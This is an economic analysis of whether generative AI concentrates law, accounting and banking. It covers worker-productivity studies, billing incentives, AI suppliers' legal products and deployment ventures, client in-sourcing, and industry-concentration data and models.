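Recent studies confirm the older pattern for some kinds of work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem from several documents and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap fell to 0.139. When the researchers took the assistant away, the gap among those who had used it was 0.200. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an AI assistant for customer-service staff narrowed the gap in customer ratings between weaker and stronger workers, though it disrupted the workflow of some top performers (*Generative AI in Action* (2026)).

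Other studies find that stronger workers gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers showing that productivity gains went mainly to the experienced ones. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) describes a writing experiment at a financial technology firm, where AI helped people do unfamiliar work faster but didn't close the gap between novices and experts. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. The gains depended on people's skill in drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained.

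These results are fairly consistent if who benefits depends on the kind of task. AI helps the weakest performers most when the task includes all the information needed and the model can write a good answer, but experience helps more when the user has to notice that an answer is wrong. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, probably move more work into the second group, because the human's job becomes judging the result. Direct experiments on agents and professionals are scarce, but hiring data are consistent with this. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to AI agents is associated with 4.8% fewer job postings over six months. In every month from October 2025 to June 2026, postings for senior and experienced workers held up better than the rest.

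### From workers to firms

AI can narrow gaps between workers without narrowing gaps between firms. In a hypothetical example using the consulting figures, staff at a small firm produce 100 units of work each and staff at a large firm produce 140. If the small firm's staff gain 43% and the large firm's gain 17%, output per person rises to 143 and 164, and the large firm's lead shrinks from 40% to 15%. But those consultants all worked for the same leading firm. Large firms also employ weak performers and beginners, and AI helps them just as much. The gap between firms therefore narrows only if such people make up a larger share of staff at small firms.

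The few results on businesses are less encouraging than those on workers. Cruces and colleagues summarise a field experiment in Kenya in which AI business advice had no significant average effect on entrepreneurs' revenue or profit. The advice helped owners who were already doing well and hurt those doing badly.

Small firms could also benefit if experienced people gain most from AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) suggests that professional work may shift from pairing seniors with juniors to pairing seniors with AI. Having no juniors could then be less of a disadvantage for a small firm of experienced partners. For example, a matter might need 20 hours of a partner's judgment and 100 hours of junior work. A large firm that pays $500 an hour for the partner and $150 for juniors would spend $25,000. At a small firm without juniors, a partner would do the routine part in 60 hours, for a total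 of $40,000. If AI removed 80% of the routine hours at both firms, the costs would fall to $13,000 and $16,000.

With AI, the large firm is still cheaper, but by $3,000 instead of $15,000, so the cost of offices and management matters more. If these overheads add $5,000 per matter at the large firm and $1,000 at the small one, the small firm becomes cheaper, at $17,000 against $18,000. Before AI, the same overheads would have left it $11,000 more expensive. A large firm can respond by cutting its juniors and then its floor space, although making staff redundant and getting out of leases takes time.

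Some lawyers at larger firms doubt that they will need to cut junior staff. Bloomberg Government's commentary *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work* acknowledges that on small matters a senior lawyer can now sometimes do the junior's task. But it argues that on large, complex matters AI makes juniors more productive and lets them take on work that used to need someone more senior. If demand grows fast enough, a firm with many juniors would then have more capacity to sell, and its headcount would again be an advantage.

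### Hourly billing, partner votes and old systems

Advocates of new firms add that large firms will be slow to use AI fully even when they can afford it. In law the main reason is the billable hour. Suppose a task takes ten hours at $600 an hour, and each hour costs the firm $250. The firm earns $3,500 on a $6,000 bill. If AI cuts the task to four hours and the firm still bills by the hour, it earns $1,400. A new firm can charge a flat $3,500, spend $1,000 on the same four hours and keep $2,500, and the client pays $2,500 less than the original bill.

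The established firm could match that price, but it would earn $1,000 less on every client who would have stayed anyway. Keeping the old method is more profitable as long as the firm expects to retain more than about 71% of these clients ($2,500 divided by $3,500). But if it can sell the six saved hours elsewhere at the usual profit of $350 an hour, it earns another $2,100 per client, and matching the flat fee is more profitable even if every client would have stayed. Hourly billing therefore holds a firm back most when it is short of other work.

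Tremendous' blog post *Software Is Eating Law* (2026) imagines one partner and one associate handling a deal that used to take ten associates, and concludes that big firms "can never fully switch away from the billable hour". "Never" is too strong, since the post acknowledges that clients already make big firms do some flat-rate work, but the switch would be hard for partners. If each of ten associates brings in $400,000 a year more than they cost, the partners share $4 million, and a change to one associate puts $3.6 million of that at risk. Partners have to agree to the change, including those who will retire before it pays off. The founder of a new firm can staff deals this way without risking existing income or having to persuade anyone.

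These incentives differ between the professions. A bank does not charge by the hour, so a cheaper loan review adds directly to its profit. Auditors usually agree a fee in advance, so they benefit from any time they save until the client renegotiates, and studies cited in the OECD note link AI adoption to lower audit fees. Old computer systems are the larger obstacle for banks. Firms' reasons for not adopting AI include incompatibility with these systems and dependence on the suppliers who maintain them. A new bank has no old systems to connect, but it also has few customers.

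Large firms do have an advantage in finding out what works. The British firm Ashurst tested AI with more than 400 staff over five months, measured time saved, accuracy and quality, and used the results to guide its spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says*. For *Generative AI and Accounting*, KPMG worked with Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues to analyse 1.4 million prompts from about 2,500 of its staff and identify what the best users do differently. A five-person practice cannot run studies like these, but it can copy the published lessons, and Anand found that a simple map of the concepts involved reduced the spread between users. Large firms can copy a small rival's tools just as easily, but they cannot quickly match its low overheads or its freedom to charge less.

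The amount of business at stake varies by segment. According to Activant Capital, AI-native firms, which have AI do most of the production work from the start, rarely compete with the largest US law firms. They seek consumer, immigration and small-business work, while the largest firms rely on matters that could decide whether a client succeeds or fails. Mid-sized firms may be the most exposed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms' Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market*, another commentary, predicts a squeeze on firms that have neither a famous name nor the technology to do routine work cheaply. It makes an exception for mid-sized firms with well-known practices and few juniors per partner, a structure that used to make them less profitable than their bigger rivals. Small firms could win a good deal of work from mid-sized firms without taking any from the top four.

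## The case that the gains go to AI suppliers, investors and clients

The arguments for large firms and for small firms both assume that a professional firm keeps the money it saves with AI. A third view is that others will take it. AI suppliers, the companies that sell models or products built on them, could capture most of the saving through their prices. Investors could collect it through the companies they own, and clients could claim it in lower fees. The ranking of the firms might then hardly change, even if they all had less work.

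### Who keeps the saving from a rented model

In the earlier example, a law firm sells a contract review for $1,000, of which $800 goes to labour and $200 covers the office and an ordinary profit. AI halves the labour cost, saving $400, and the supplier spends $20 running the model, which leaves $380 to share out. If firms compete for every client, the split depends on who has the model and how many suppliers sell it.

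| Who has the model | Client pays | Law firm keeps | Supplier keeps | Client saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000 | $200 | – | – |
| One firm, with its own system | $1,000 | $580 | – | $0 |
| Every firm, from several equal suppliers | $620 | $200 | $0 | $380 |
| Every firm, from a single supplier | $1,000 | $200 | $380 | $0 |
| Every firm, from a supplier ahead of its rivals | $720 | $200 | $100 | $280 |

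In the last row, rival models save only $300 of labour and sell at their cost of $20. The leading supplier can charge $100 more than its rivals before firms switch, so its profit is limited to the difference between its model and the next best.

A firm that rents the model keeps $200 however good the model is. It may still have to rent, because a firm without the model would spend $800 on labour for a review that now sells for $620. Only a firm with its own system gains, and it must first recover the fixed cost of building that system. A firm that rents can still do better for a while if its clients are slow to leave or do not know how much its costs have fallen.

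### From selling a model to selling the finished task

A model company that charges by the token is paid for computing, which rivals can also supply. If it charged for the finished review, it could set its price against $800 of labour. Roberts and Wilkins quote Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital: "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." In 2026 the largest model companies moved some way from selling tools towards selling finished work, most visibly in law.

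Anthropic released a legal add-on for its Claude assistant in February. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information, fell sharply, although LawSites' *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026) describes the product as fairly modest. The fall reflected investors' fears, since nobody had yet lost much business. On 12 May, Anthropic made a larger release of more than 20 connectors, which let Claude work with the files in a firm's existing software, and 12 plugins, which package the tasks of a practice area. According to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), each plugin starts with questions for the legal team about its standard positions, its risk tolerance and when to escalate a problem. The corporate plugin reviews the documents in an acquisition and handles the disclosure schedules and closing checklist. Customers can also run some of the plugins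 as agents from their own software.

Microsoft put its Legal Agent inside Word, where most lawyers already draft. The agent reviews contracts against a company's standards and proposes tracked changes. Engineers from Robin AI, a legal software company that had failed to raise more money, were central to the work, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*. The product began as an early-access preview, and Microsoft (2026) later postponed its planned general release from mid-August to early October.

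In June, OpenAI hired a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad to lead its legal products, and in September it released Astra for Law. The product combines its GPT-6 Astra model with an index of US cases, statutes and regulations and with instructions for legal analysis. *OpenAI запускає платформу штучного інтелекту, що зацікавило користувачів з юридичних фірм* (Сизов, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that selected law firms were to get access first and that OpenAI had worked on legal applications with Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham & Watkins, Wachtell Lipton and other leading firms. On 17 November, two months after the launch, OpenAI invited every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access (*Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, 2026). If two months is typical, early access gives large firms only a short lead. The wider offer also reaches companies' legal departments, which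 are the law firms' clients.

OpenAI similarly launched a version of ChatGPT for financial services, which it developed with Morgan Stanley, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*.

The companies most exposed so far are those that sell legal software built on another company's model. Harvey and Legora, the two leading start-ups, had a combined valuation of more than $16 billion by early 2026. Harvey is now also a connector inside Claude. Thomson Reuters rebuilt its CoCounsel assistant on Anthropic's technology, and Claude can also use CoCounsel. These companies are betting that being part of the model company's product is safer than staying outside it.

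A supplier that also wants to replace the law firm would compete with the firms that rent its model. Those firms can sell the review for $620, so clients have no reason to pay the supplier more unless its service is better than anything firms could build with the rented model, or it keeps its best model for itself or for favoured customers. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition and warns that it could favour large established companies in services such as finance. A supplier that favoured large law firms in this way would help concentrate the profession.

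### The deployment ventures

Many organisations with access to a good model still struggle to fit it to their records and procedures. In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that sends engineers into businesses to do this.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) named the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs as its partners in a venture serving mid-sized companies, such as community banks. The venture now trades as Ode with Anthropic. By July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) listed Anthropic, Blackstone and itself as the founders and Goldman Sachs among the investors. According to Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026), the $1.5 billion venture installs Anthropic's models where possible and rivals' models otherwise. In October, Anthropic also agreed with the London private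 equity firm Hg to back a separate European consultancy. According to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026), the consultancy was expected to open by the end of the year with hubs in London and Berlin.

OpenAI's venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, is larger. OpenAI owns a majority stake and controls the company, which has an initial investment of more than $4 billion (OpenAI, 2026). The 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, include Goldman Sachs, the Spanish bank BBVA and the consultancies McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reported that the investors have a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year for five years, a term absent from OpenAI's announcement. If the return compounds, $4 billion would become about $9 billion. If the venture earned less, the guarantor,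 presumably OpenAI, would have to make up the difference.

BBVA is a customer as well as an investor. Its staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some AI agents check others' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A credit officer would still need to check a tool that is wrong one time in five. But the case shows that a large bank with its own staff could not get as far alone, which weakens the argument that size is enough to make good use of AI.

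The ventures can readily sell to the companies their investors own, and OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The ventures compete most directly with the professions in consulting, which the Big Four sell alongside audits. For now, Anthropic has its partner network, which includes Deloitte and PwC, lead projects at the largest companies, while Ode takes on mid-sized ones.

It is unclear how profitable this will be. In November, Ode was pushing clients to pay for results, while private equity firms and AI companies were still working out how to charge and how to hire enough engineers (The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*). OpenAI typically places one to five engineers with a client for months or years. Such a business grows mainly by hiring, as consultancies and law firms do, so it may have lower margins than a software company.

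### Investors on several sides

Some investors have spread their holdings so that it hardly matters which kind of company wins. Sequoia has backed Harvey, Anthropic, Ode and the AI-native law firm Crosby. Blackstone pays large law firms for advice, but it also co-founded Ode and led investment in Norm Ai, which has started its own AI-native law firm. An investor who puts $100 million into each of four companies and loses three of the stakes still profits if the fourth grows tenfold.

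Investors who spread their bets may still not make a profit, because they have to pay for their stakes. Harvey and Legora are worth $16 billion only if they eventually earn very large profits, and they may not if model companies include the same features in an ordinary subscription.

The third view also overlaps with the first, because some of the investors are large professional firms. Goldman Sachs has invested in both deployment ventures, Citi has invested in Norm Ai, and the law firm Cooley has a stake in Crosby. If suppliers take the gain, a large bank can recover part of it as a shareholder. A community bank is much less likely to be offered such a stake.

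Private equity funds can also influence the market as buyers. A fund that owns hundreds of companies can have all of them use the same AI-based legal service. Roberts and Wilkins point out that this requires no change in the rules on who may practise law.

Other investors buy the licensed firm itself, as private equity has done in accounting. Carta, which sells software that companies and funds use to record who owns their shares, has about $500 million in annual recurring revenue. In 2026 it bought Avantia, a British law firm built around AI that served more than 200 asset managers and is now called Carta Law. Carta's chief executive, Henry Ward, argues that private equity firms pay top law firms too much for routine, high-volume work. Carta already has many of these clients' ownership records and a reason to talk to them, so it can offer them legal work at little extra selling cost. Roberts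 and Wilkins think Carta could later move from routine work to the advice that leading law firms depend on, though this is still a guess. In most US states, the ban on non-lawyer ownership would stop Carta from buying a law firm in the same way.

### Clients that keep the work

Clients could gain by paying lower fees or by doing the work themselves. Suppose a company has 3,000 hours of routine legal work a year. Its own lawyer does 1,500 hours, and an outside firm does the rest at $500 an hour, for $750,000. AI then halves the time all this work takes. The outside firm passes on the whole saving and cuts its bill to $375,000. But the company's lawyer can now do all the work in the same 1,500 hours, at no extra salary, so the firm loses the client despite the lower bill.

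The best-known figures come from the *2025 Law Department Survey* by the legal consultancy Harbor, as Roberts and Wilkins report it. It found that 65% of corporate legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years, and 85% had staff or committees dedicated to AI. The share expecting to spend more on outside lawyers had fallen from 58% to 37%. Roberts and Wilkins also report, without naming the surveys, that 64% expect AI to reduce their reliance on outside lawyers and that in-house use of generative AI rose from 23% to 52% in a year.

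These surveys count departments rather than dollars, so a department that kept one type of contract in-house counts the same as one that halved its outside spending. The figures don't show that AI was the reason, since companies were building up their legal departments to save money long before generative AI. A real shift to in-house work should eventually lower the share of legal budgets that goes to outside providers, which has long been about 60%. The figures also cover only legal work. A company can use AI to do more of its own bookkeeping and tax returns, but it cannot do its own external audit.

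Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of Lawtrades told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic's legal tools were a "clear win" for in-house teams short of money, though she thought specialised tools would still be needed (*Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*). Clients may also gain bargaining power over the work they still send to law firms. Eric Dodson Greenberg, general counsel of Cox Media Group, argues that a client's AI system can record the reasoning behind each contract and negotiation, so the client keeps that knowledge. A company with such records could compare law firms by their results and rely less on their reputations. That would weaken the largest firms' advantages in data and reputation.

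Measured concentration can still rise when clients bring work in-house. Suppose the four largest firms earn $20 million in a $100 million market, all from work that clients cannot do themselves. If clients take back $16 million of routine work from the other firms, the four-firm share rises from 20% to about 24%, even though the four largest firms have won no new clients.

### Competition among suppliers

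Suppliers can keep the saving only if customers have no good alternative, and so far customers have had many. The OECD brief estimates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers rose from 9 to 47, and a model typically stays among the best available for its price for only a few months. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a market close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost. The third row of the table shows this case, with the whole saving going to clients.

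OpenAI has yet to turn the value its customers receive into profit. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its operating loss widened to about $10.9 billion (GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026)). Part of that loss comes from spending on future models, so it does not prove that OpenAI sells its current ones below cost.

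Lower prices per token do not always mean lower bills, because AI agents use far more tokens for each task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80% while usage rises tenfold, the bill doubles. Switching suppliers may also become harder. A firm that has connected one supplier's model to all its files and taught it the firm's standard positions would have to repeat some of that work with a new supplier, so the current one can raise its price by nearly as much as the move would cost. Anthropic has made its legal plugins open source, which should reduce that cost. Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale to push towards fewer model companies in the long run, and the OECD brief considers the same risk likely to grow. If they are right, the split could move from the third row of the table towards the fourth.

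### Licences, liability and trust

A supplier that sells finished work also has to answer for it. Microsoft's Legal Agent cites support for each suggested edit and leaves the user to approve it (ABA Journal's *Microsoft introduces new legal artificial intelligence tool*), so the lawyer remains responsible for the contract. An AI company that wanted to sign audit opinions or take insured deposits would need the same licence or charter as any accounting firm or bank. Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters argues that control of legal work depends on whether the output is accurate, grounded in authoritative sources and defensible, rather than on where the work starts (Emerging Europe's *Claude for Legal arrives*). His company sells such sources and so has a commercial interest in this view, but clients who face a lawsuit over a bad contract have reason to agree.

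These protections reserve only the signature, and most of the cost lies in the drafting and checking that come before it. If a supplier did 90% of the work on an audit, the accounting firm would still sign the opinion, but it would have to justify its fee with the remaining 10% and the liability it carries. Carta's purchase also shows that an outsider can buy a licence where the law allows it.

For now, the largest law firms are keeping much of what they earn. Profit per lawyer at the 100 highest-grossing US firms has risen by nearly 54% since 2019, according to a Thomson Reuters and Georgetown report that Roberts and Wilkins cite, and clients still pay for about 90% of legal work by the hour. Much of that rise came before legal AI worked well, and Roberts and Wilkins attribute it largely to higher rates on work that clients are afraid to move to another firm. Clients who accept higher rates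 for such work each year are unlikely to insist on a discount when AI makes it cheaper to do. Routine work is easier to move, so clients are more likely to get the savings there.

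## What industry data show about computing, AI and concentration

If AI favours the largest firms, the industries that use it most should become more concentrated, and if it favours small firms, they should become less so. If AI suppliers, investors and clients take the gains, market shares should hardly move. Economists have looked for these patterns in industry data, first for earlier computer systems, which mostly helped large firms, and more recently for AI, where the results changed around 2019.

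### Superstar firms before AI

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses the US Economic Census, which collects sales and payroll every five years from all business establishments in the sectors it covers, including those of private partnerships as well as listed companies. The data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover 676 industries in six sectors, with about 80% of US employment. The researchers calculated the share held by the four largest firms in each industry and averaged the results by sector. Four of the sectors are shown below, with changes in percentage points.

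| Sector | Period | Average four-firm share | Average rise per five years | Rise over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 1982–2012 | 13.6% | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Finance | 1992–2012 | 28.2% | 1.79 | 7.2 |
| Retail | 1982–2012 | 22.1% | 2.34 | 14.0 |
| Manufacturing | 1982–2012 | 43.0% | 1.00 | 6.0 |

Law and accounting firms belong to the services sector, where the four-firm share rose by only 0.15 points a year. Over 30 years, that would add 4.5 points and roughly double the share of the top four law firms, since Roberts and Wilkins found no law firm with much more than 1% of the market. But changes varied widely between service industries. The standard deviation of the five-year changes was 4.5 points, six times the average change, so the four-firm share probably fell in many industries. Autor and colleagues advise caution about finance because banks earn much of their income from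 the gap between lending and deposit rates, which makes their output hard to measure.

They attribute the rise to the growth of superstar firms. A more productive firm has lower costs, charges lower prices and sells more. If customers compare prices more closely, or if a new technology is profitable mainly at large scale, sales move from less productive firms to the leaders. Concentration then rises without any anticompetitive conduct. Several findings fit this account. Industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, and the leaders' share of sales rose by more than their share of workers. Trends were similar in Europe, where competition authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms. In services, though, the link with productivity is statistically clear for the 20-firm share and the HHI but not for the four-firm share.

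Autor and colleagues could estimate markups only in manufacturing, because the census collects too little about costs elsewhere. By one of their methods, the average manufacturing markup, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 in 1982 to 1.8 in 2012. The median firm's markup was flat or fell in some of their estimates, so the increase came from the largest firms.

Concentration was rising long before firms had computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the share of assets and sales held by the top 1% of US corporations rose persistently over a century. The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In each industry, it closely followed spending on research and information technology (IT). Computers may therefore be the latest in a series of technologies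 with high fixed costs.

ITIF (2021), published by a think tank that disputes the idea of a growing monopoly problem, found that the average four-firm share rose by just one percentage point between 2002 and 2017, less than half the pace in the services row of the table. It also found that the industries most concentrated in 2002 were the most likely to become less concentrated. Chance alone would produce some of that, because an industry measured at an unusually high point tends to fall back. The slow average rise is stronger evidence, and it suggests that IT had a modest effect on concentration in a typical industry, even in the years when firms were investing heavily in it.

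### Proprietary software and software anyone can buy

Technology is only one of the possible causes Autor and colleagues list. Bessen (2018), in *The Policy Challenge of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technology's effect depends on who can get it. Many restaurants use the same off-the-shelf system to take orders and payments. It improves their service but gives none of them a lasting advantage, because every competitor can buy it too. Walmart's logistics system and large banks' systems do give an advantage, because they cost a great deal to develop but little to extend to another customer, and rivals cannot buy them.

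Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, tested this idea across US industries. Those that used more proprietary IT were more concentrated, and their concentration rose faster. Concentration could instead have increased IT use, since dominant firms can better afford to build software. Bessen therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects an industry's use of IT and is assumed to affect its concentration only through that use. The link remained strong, and proprietary IT accounted for most of the growth in concentration. The four largest firms in each industry benefited most. Mergers and the entry of new firms were not associated with the increase, according to the 2018 article.

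That article also compares the 50 largest listed US companies with the rest. Until 1999, revenue per employee grew at about the same rate in both groups, but from 2000 to 2014 it grew substantially faster at the largest companies. The timing fits the spread of large proprietary systems, but also other explanations, such as globalisation. The instrumental-variable result is stronger evidence, although it depends on an assumption about the instrument that the data cannot fully confirm.

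Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied census records of about 5,000 firms in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*. They found that greater investment in IT was associated with higher sales and more concentration, while its effect on employment was smaller and less clear. In their model, IT lets a firm copy the routines of its most efficient establishment to all its other locations, so its revenue grows faster than its workforce.

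Bessen's distinction also applies to AI. A law firm that spends $100 million on a custom system is like Walmart, while one that pays for an ordinary Claude subscription is like the restaurant. Bessen expected machine learning to widen the gap between leaders and the rest because it requires skilled staff and access to large datasets. But in 2018, a firm that wanted to make serious use of machine learning usually had to train its own models.

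### Service chains in more local markets

Leading firms' gains did not always leave customers with fewer choices. In *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023) examined records of almost every private establishment in the United States from 1977 to 2013, grouped into 445 industries. The largest firms grew mainly by opening in places new to them. For the top 10% of firms in an industry, 94% of employment growth came from expansion across metropolitan areas rather than within them.

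They again attribute this to a fixed cost. The restaurant chain Cheesecake Factory designs its dishes in a central kitchen in California and teaches them to the kitchen managers of every branch. It grew from 61 restaurants in 2003 to 214 in 2018, while its headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450. Across industries, a 10% rise in the number of establishments per firm was associated with about 15% more jobs in headquarters and research centres.

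As a result, national concentration rose and local concentration fell, as in the earlier example of a national bank that opens in ten towns. The local decline occurred in cities of all sizes and was largest in small ones, because the chains took customers from established local firms. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg estimate that official price statistics miss much of the benefit to customers. They put the missing productivity growth at about 0.5% a year nationally and 1.2% in the smallest cities.

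Finance, excluding commercial banks, had the largest rise in establishments per firm of any sector, about 35%. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg left out commercial banks because a 1994 law removed restrictions on banking across state lines, so banks could have expanded without any new technology.

The same pattern could appear in parts of the professions. If AI let a national accounting firm serve small businesses in towns where it has no office, those businesses would have one more firm to choose from, and national concentration would rise. A multinational that needs an audit would gain no extra choice, because it already chooses among the same four networks wherever it is based.

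### AI and growth from 2010 to 2018

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured listed US companies' investment in AI by the share of their employees who worked on it. To identify these workers, they rated each skill in 180 million job advertisements by how often it appeared alongside machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing, then looked for the highest-rated skills in a database of 535 million people's job histories. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's share of AI workers between 2010 and 2018 was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value.

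Babina and colleagues found that sales and staff grew at nearly the same rate, whereas with earlier IT, revenue grew faster than employment. They found no sign that AI had cut operating costs. The companies grew by creating new products, and they registered more trademarks and product patents. This result is therefore limited as evidence about professional firms, because much of the expected gain from AI in law and accounting comes from doing the same work in fewer hours.

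The evidence that AI caused the growth is fairly good. Companies that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two to three years after the investment. Babina and colleagues also used an instrumental variable based on whether a company had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. Companies that had done so found it easier to hire AI graduates when demand took off, and they grew faster too.

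The link between AI and growth was much stronger among already large companies, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The concentration result is a correlation that was not tested for causation in the same way, but it is the most direct evidence from these years for the view that AI favours the largest firms.

### The weaker link since 2019

Firooz and colleagues reproduced the industry result and repeated the test on later years. They measured AI by the share of an industry's job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Across all US advertisements, this share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025. They compared industries within the same broad sector and controlled for starting sales, employment and wages. The table shows the change associated with one standard deviation higher growth in an industry's AI job share.

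| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +0.081 (8.1 points) | +0.001 (0.1 points) |
| HHI | +30% | +0.6% |
| Markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |
| Number of industries | 88 | 86 |

The link with concentration was large in the first period and absent in the second. The change is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference between 0.081 and 0.001 is nearly four times its standard error if the two periods are independent. However, the standard errors are based on only 13 broad sectors, which makes them less reliable than they appear. The main samples contain only industries with at least five listed companies. When Firooz and colleagues included all industries, about 160 to 170, the concentration result held. The markup result held only for the later period, and the link for 2010–2018 fell to zero.

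AI may still be helping large firms despite the weaker link. Job advertisements identify companies that build AI, and in the 2010s most serious users had to build it. Now a company can give every employee a chatbot without hiring AI specialists, so the same measure misses much of the AI in use. The search terms also include "Transformers" and "Copilot", which could match advertisements for electricians and airline pilots. Errors like these tend to push an estimated link towards zero.

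Another difficulty is that most of the effect of generative AI would come too late to appear in figures that end in 2025. AI advertisements rose fastest after 2023, and in the data that Babina and colleagues used, sales growth followed AI investment by two to three years.

Even if the link really is zero, more than one of the three views could explain it. Market shares would not change if suppliers and clients took the gains, or if the gains of large and small adopters cancelled out. The positive link with markups does not rule out the first explanation. A firm that passes on its whole saving should earn no more above its cost, but its markup can still rise. In the earlier contract-review example, competition passes the whole saving to the client, and the law firm's markup rises from 1.25 to 1.48. Firooz and colleagues calculate markups from sales and the direct cost of what a company sells,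 so their measure could rise in the same way. Algorithmic pricing, which large firms are more likely to use, could also explain the link with markups.

### Why concentration could rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with the model introduced earlier, in which concentration first rises and then falls as AI spreads.

1. Firms differ in productivity. More productive firms are larger, and their customers are less sensitive to price, so they charge higher markups. With the values chosen for the model, a firm of typical size has a markup of about 1.16, and one that sells three times as much has a markup of about 1.22.
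2. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone, or pay a fixed cost and add a combination of AI and workers with AI skills. It adopts AI if π₁(φ) − Ωφ is greater than π₀(φ). Here φ is the firm's productivity, π₁ and π₀ are its profits with and without AI, and Ωφ is the fixed cost. Only firms above a certain productivity, which are also the largest, find this worthwhile.
3. When AI becomes cheaper, existing users take sales from the rest, while firms just below the threshold adopt it and win some of those sales back.

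A simpler, invented industry illustrates the last step. It has ten firms. The largest sells 19 units and the other nine sell 9 each, for a total of 100. AI multiplies an adopter's sales by 1.5 at first and by 2 once AI is cheaper, while sales at firms without AI stay the same.

| Firms using AI | Effect on an adopter's sales | Largest firm's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19% |
| The largest | × 1.5 | 26% |
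| The largest | × 2 | 32% |
| The largest and four others | × 2 | 25% |
| All ten | × 2 | 19% |

The largest firm ends with the share it had at the start, so late adopters only recover what they had lost. In a real industry, some might close or sell to a rival before they could adopt. The model leaves out this possibility because it has a fixed number of producers and compares long-run outcomes. This omission could matter a good deal in professions where large firms are buying small ones.

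In the full model, concentration is the share of sales held by the top 10% of firms. It peaks near 15% adoption, partly because of arithmetic. While adoption is low, each new adopter is in the top 10%, so its growth adds to the group's share. Once adoption has spread well beyond the top 10%, most new adopters take sales from that group. The top 1%'s share also rises and then falls.

Firooz and colleagues took most of the model's parameters from earlier research or assumed them. They chose the other five so that the model would roughly match five facts about the US economy.

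| Fact | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in the price of AI | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Share of firms using AI | 18% | 15.2% |
| Share of workers employed by those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| Pay of workers with AI skills relative to others | 1.65 | 1.61 |

Some of these facts are approximations. Graphics processor prices, which fell about 43-fold between 2010 and 2025, stand in for the price of AI, and the figure for the final years is an extrapolation. The pay gap is between college and high-school graduates. More importantly, none of the five facts concerns concentration, so the 15% turning point comes from the model's assumptions, not from historical market shares.

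US adoption has since passed that level. The 18% comes from a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, and Fortune reported that the bureau's figure had reached about a quarter of businesses by December 2026. If the model is right, concentration should now be falling as AI spreads. But the turning point applies only to adoption as measured in that survey. A survey of senior executives in four countries, which Firooz and colleagues cite, put adoption at about 70% in the same months.

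The model also fits the dates poorly. The Census Bureau's survey found that fewer than 5% of US businesses used AI in late 2023. Adoption was therefore well below 15% for most of 2019–2025, and the model would predict that AI was still raising concentration. Either the link must have disappeared in those years for some other reason, or the turning point must be well below 15%.

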